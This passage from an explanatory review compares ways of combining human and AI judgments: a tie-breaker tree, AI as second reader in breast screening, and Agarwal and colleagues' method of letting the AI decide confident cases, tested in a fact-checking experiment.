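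The pooled rates for advised people give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either. The tie-breakers sided with the AI on 71% of its right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. They never saw the AI's answer, so their d′ only measures how well their votes separated its right answers from its wrong ones. That separation was hardly better than advised people's. On these averages, nearly all of the tree's advantage comes from the tie-breakers siding with the AI more often.

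The worked case shows what this means for a single advised person.

| Advised person | Adopts right opposing advice | Adopts wrong opposing advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the pooled data | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Same discrimination, no reluctance | 59% | 41% | 78.2% |
| Same discrimination, as willing as a tie-breaker | 70% | 54% | 79.3% |
| Much better discrimination (d′ = 1.5), same reluctance | 55% | 8% | 82.0% |

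Following the AI more often would bring one person within half a point of the tree, but only better discrimination would take the person and the AI together clearly past the AI alone. The researchers blame both too little reliance on the AI and poor discrimination, though their abstract mentions only discrimination. They note that in the hotel reviews, following the AI more often would have been enough to match the tree. In the book reviews, where people and the AI were both right more than 80% of the time, advised people would have needed much better discrimination.

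The model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. The researchers estimated *h* and *f* from the same data, so this is a weaker test than it sounds. It mostly shows that assuming independent errors did not often make the model's prediction wrong.

### How far the reanalysis can be trusted

The tree uses up to two people per case, with averages between 1.20 and 1.49 across the datasets, while the advised condition uses one. A second opinion would probably help advised people too, but the reanalysis did not give them one, so part of the 4.45 points may come from asking more people.

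The choice of tie-breaker matters a great deal. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers sorted them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. A weak first judge did 17 points better in a tree with a strong tie-breaker than with advice, but one point worse in a tree with a weak one. Compared with advice, a strong first judge gained 5.6 points with a strong tie-breaker and lost 2.9 with a weak one. The researchers suggest saving senior staff for the disagreements. However, they sorted people by the same answers they then fed into the tree, so some "strong" tie-breakers had been lucky on those cases, and the real benefit of a senior tie-breaker is probably smaller.

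The tree does badly when people are close to guessing. The researchers also compared it with 16 conditions in which people saw an explanation or other extra information from the AI. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, where people alone scored 51% and the AI 87%. By the formula, the tree would reach only about 69% with such people, because when the first person disagrees with a correct AI answer, a tie-breaker who is guessing rejects that answer half the time.

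People in the datasets also did not know they were part of a tree. A real tie-breaker would know that the case had already caused a disagreement, and might examine it more carefully or lean towards the colleague. A first judge who knows that someone else will catch mistakes might be less careful.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied something close to the tree, with professionals settling the disagreements. In British breast screening, two readers assess each mammogram, and others arbitrate when they disagree. The researchers took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader with an AI built by Google, and had pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrate when the AI and the first reader disagreed.

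Screening with the AI was about as accurate as screening by two human readers. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled, was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 40%.

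Arbitrators also removed most of the cancer detections the AI had added. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later. After arbitration, fewer than a tenth were still flagged. In 93 cases, arbitrators overruled the AI when it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, so some of the decisions to overrule it were reasonable, but in 24 it had marked only the cancer.

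Unlike the tree's tie-breakers, who judge blind, these arbitrators assessed the AI's findings. One of the centres also sent every recall to arbitration, even when both readers agreed. The study therefore doesn't show what blind tie-breakers would have done, but it shows that a second opinion can bring back the reluctance the tree is meant to avoid.

### Letting the AI decide when it is sure

There are more ways to divide cases between people and an AI, and to show people its assessments, than anyone can test. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) argue that one measurement is enough to choose among them.

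Their AI gives each case a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. V(*x*) is the share of cases that people decide correctly after seeing the assessment *x*. Researchers can estimate it by showing people every assessment and recording how often they are right for each value of *x*.

An AI that decides alone is right with probability *x* if it answers yes and 1 − *x* if it answers no. The best result available at each level of assessment is therefore

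W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

If V(*x*) is the largest of the three, a person should decide. Otherwise the AI should.

V also determines whether it is better to reveal the AI's exact assessment or blur it. In the experiment, people were right about 73% of the time on statements the AI rated at 24% and about 79% of the time on statements it rated at 81%. If a mixture of these statements were all shown with their average rating of 57%, people would be right about 64% of the time, compared with about 76% if they saw the exact ratings. When V curves upward like this everywhere, showing the exact assessment is always at least as good as blurring it. In other settings, V may curve the other way, for example if people stop checking once the AI sounds confident, and then hiding some assessments can help.

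The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or on which cases the designer chooses to send them. The researchers did not expect this assumption to hold exactly, so they tested its predictions.

### The fact-checking experiment

Participants recruited on Prolific judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance to win $20. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, was right 73.3% of the time by itself.

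In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's assessment on screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost as often as the AI, but not always on the same statements. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true or false than on those it rated closest to 50%.

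In September, another 2,000 people worked under five designs, with eight statements under each.

| Design | Predicted from the July data | Measured in September |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person decides, sees the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Person decides, sees one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when sure, person decides the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
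| AI decides when sure, person decides the rest with its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results, which is good support for the method. The largest error was for people without the AI. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. The 73.5% is July's actual result, because that design was already in use.

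The best design beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, a small but statistically reliable gain. Showing people the AI's assessment on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's figure is little help to people when it falls in the middle range.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked how much a design could gain by also collecting people's own views. They built a statistical classifier that used the AI's assessment and the person's reported probability to choose the answer more likely to be right. It scored 75.3%, against 74.9% for the best design. They conclude that collecting people's judgments adds almost nothing.

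The people whose reports fed the classifier had already seen the AI's assessment, so the study did not test judging first. Seeing the assessment made them use outside sources less often (on 63% of statements instead of 69%). The researchers estimate that this barely changed the quality of people's own information overall, though it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as very likely false. Collecting people's views before the advice would therefore probably have added little more, but the researchers did not do this. They also warn that people may exaggerate their reports if they know a machine will combine them with its own assessment.

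The same data suggest that people did worse than the classifier more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. When the researchers modelled how people combined their own information with the AI's, correcting the overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust raised it by 0.1. In an earlier study by a team that included Agarwal and Moehring, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. The researchers suspect that professionals know their own abilities better than amateurs do.

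An August 2026 revision of the paper uses the July 2024 measurement of V to estimate what a newer AI would change. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The best design would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the pair would reach only 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's assessment, they would be right 83.0% of the time, more than three points below Sol alone. Nobody worked with Sol in an experiment, so the real gap could differ from these calculations. Some of Sol's errors may also be errors in the database, since 12 of the 20 that the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

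### Whether the two papers conflict

One paper finds that independent judgments beat advice by 4.45 points, and the other finds that asking for people's judgments adds almost nothing. The results are compatible because the baselines differ. The tree's gain is measured against people who see advice and make the final decision. In the fact-checking experiment, people working that way scored about two points below the classifier, so a similar gain was possible there, but letting the AI decide the cases it was sure about had already achieved most of that gain. Both papers attribute the weakness of ordinary advice to people giving the AI's answer too little weight, and both fix this by not letting the person who sees the advice decide how much weight it gets.

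The tree also adds a second person, who brings new information, whereas the classifier's 75.3% is the most that one person's report and the AI's assessment could yield. By the tree's formula, people who are right 68.9% of the time and an AI that is right 73.3% of the time would together reach about 79% if their errors were independent. Their errors would not be independent, so the true figure would be lower, possibly below 75.3%. The tree would also need about 1.4 human judgments per statement, roughly three times as many as the design in which the AI decides when it is sure.

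The papers lead to different recommendations for cases where the AI is confident. Agarwal and colleagues would take people out of those cases, while the tree keeps a person on every case. If a law or a hospital requires a person to make each decision, the best design Agarwal and colleagues tested is ordinary advice that shows the person the AI's assessment. The tree beat that design in all 10 datasets.
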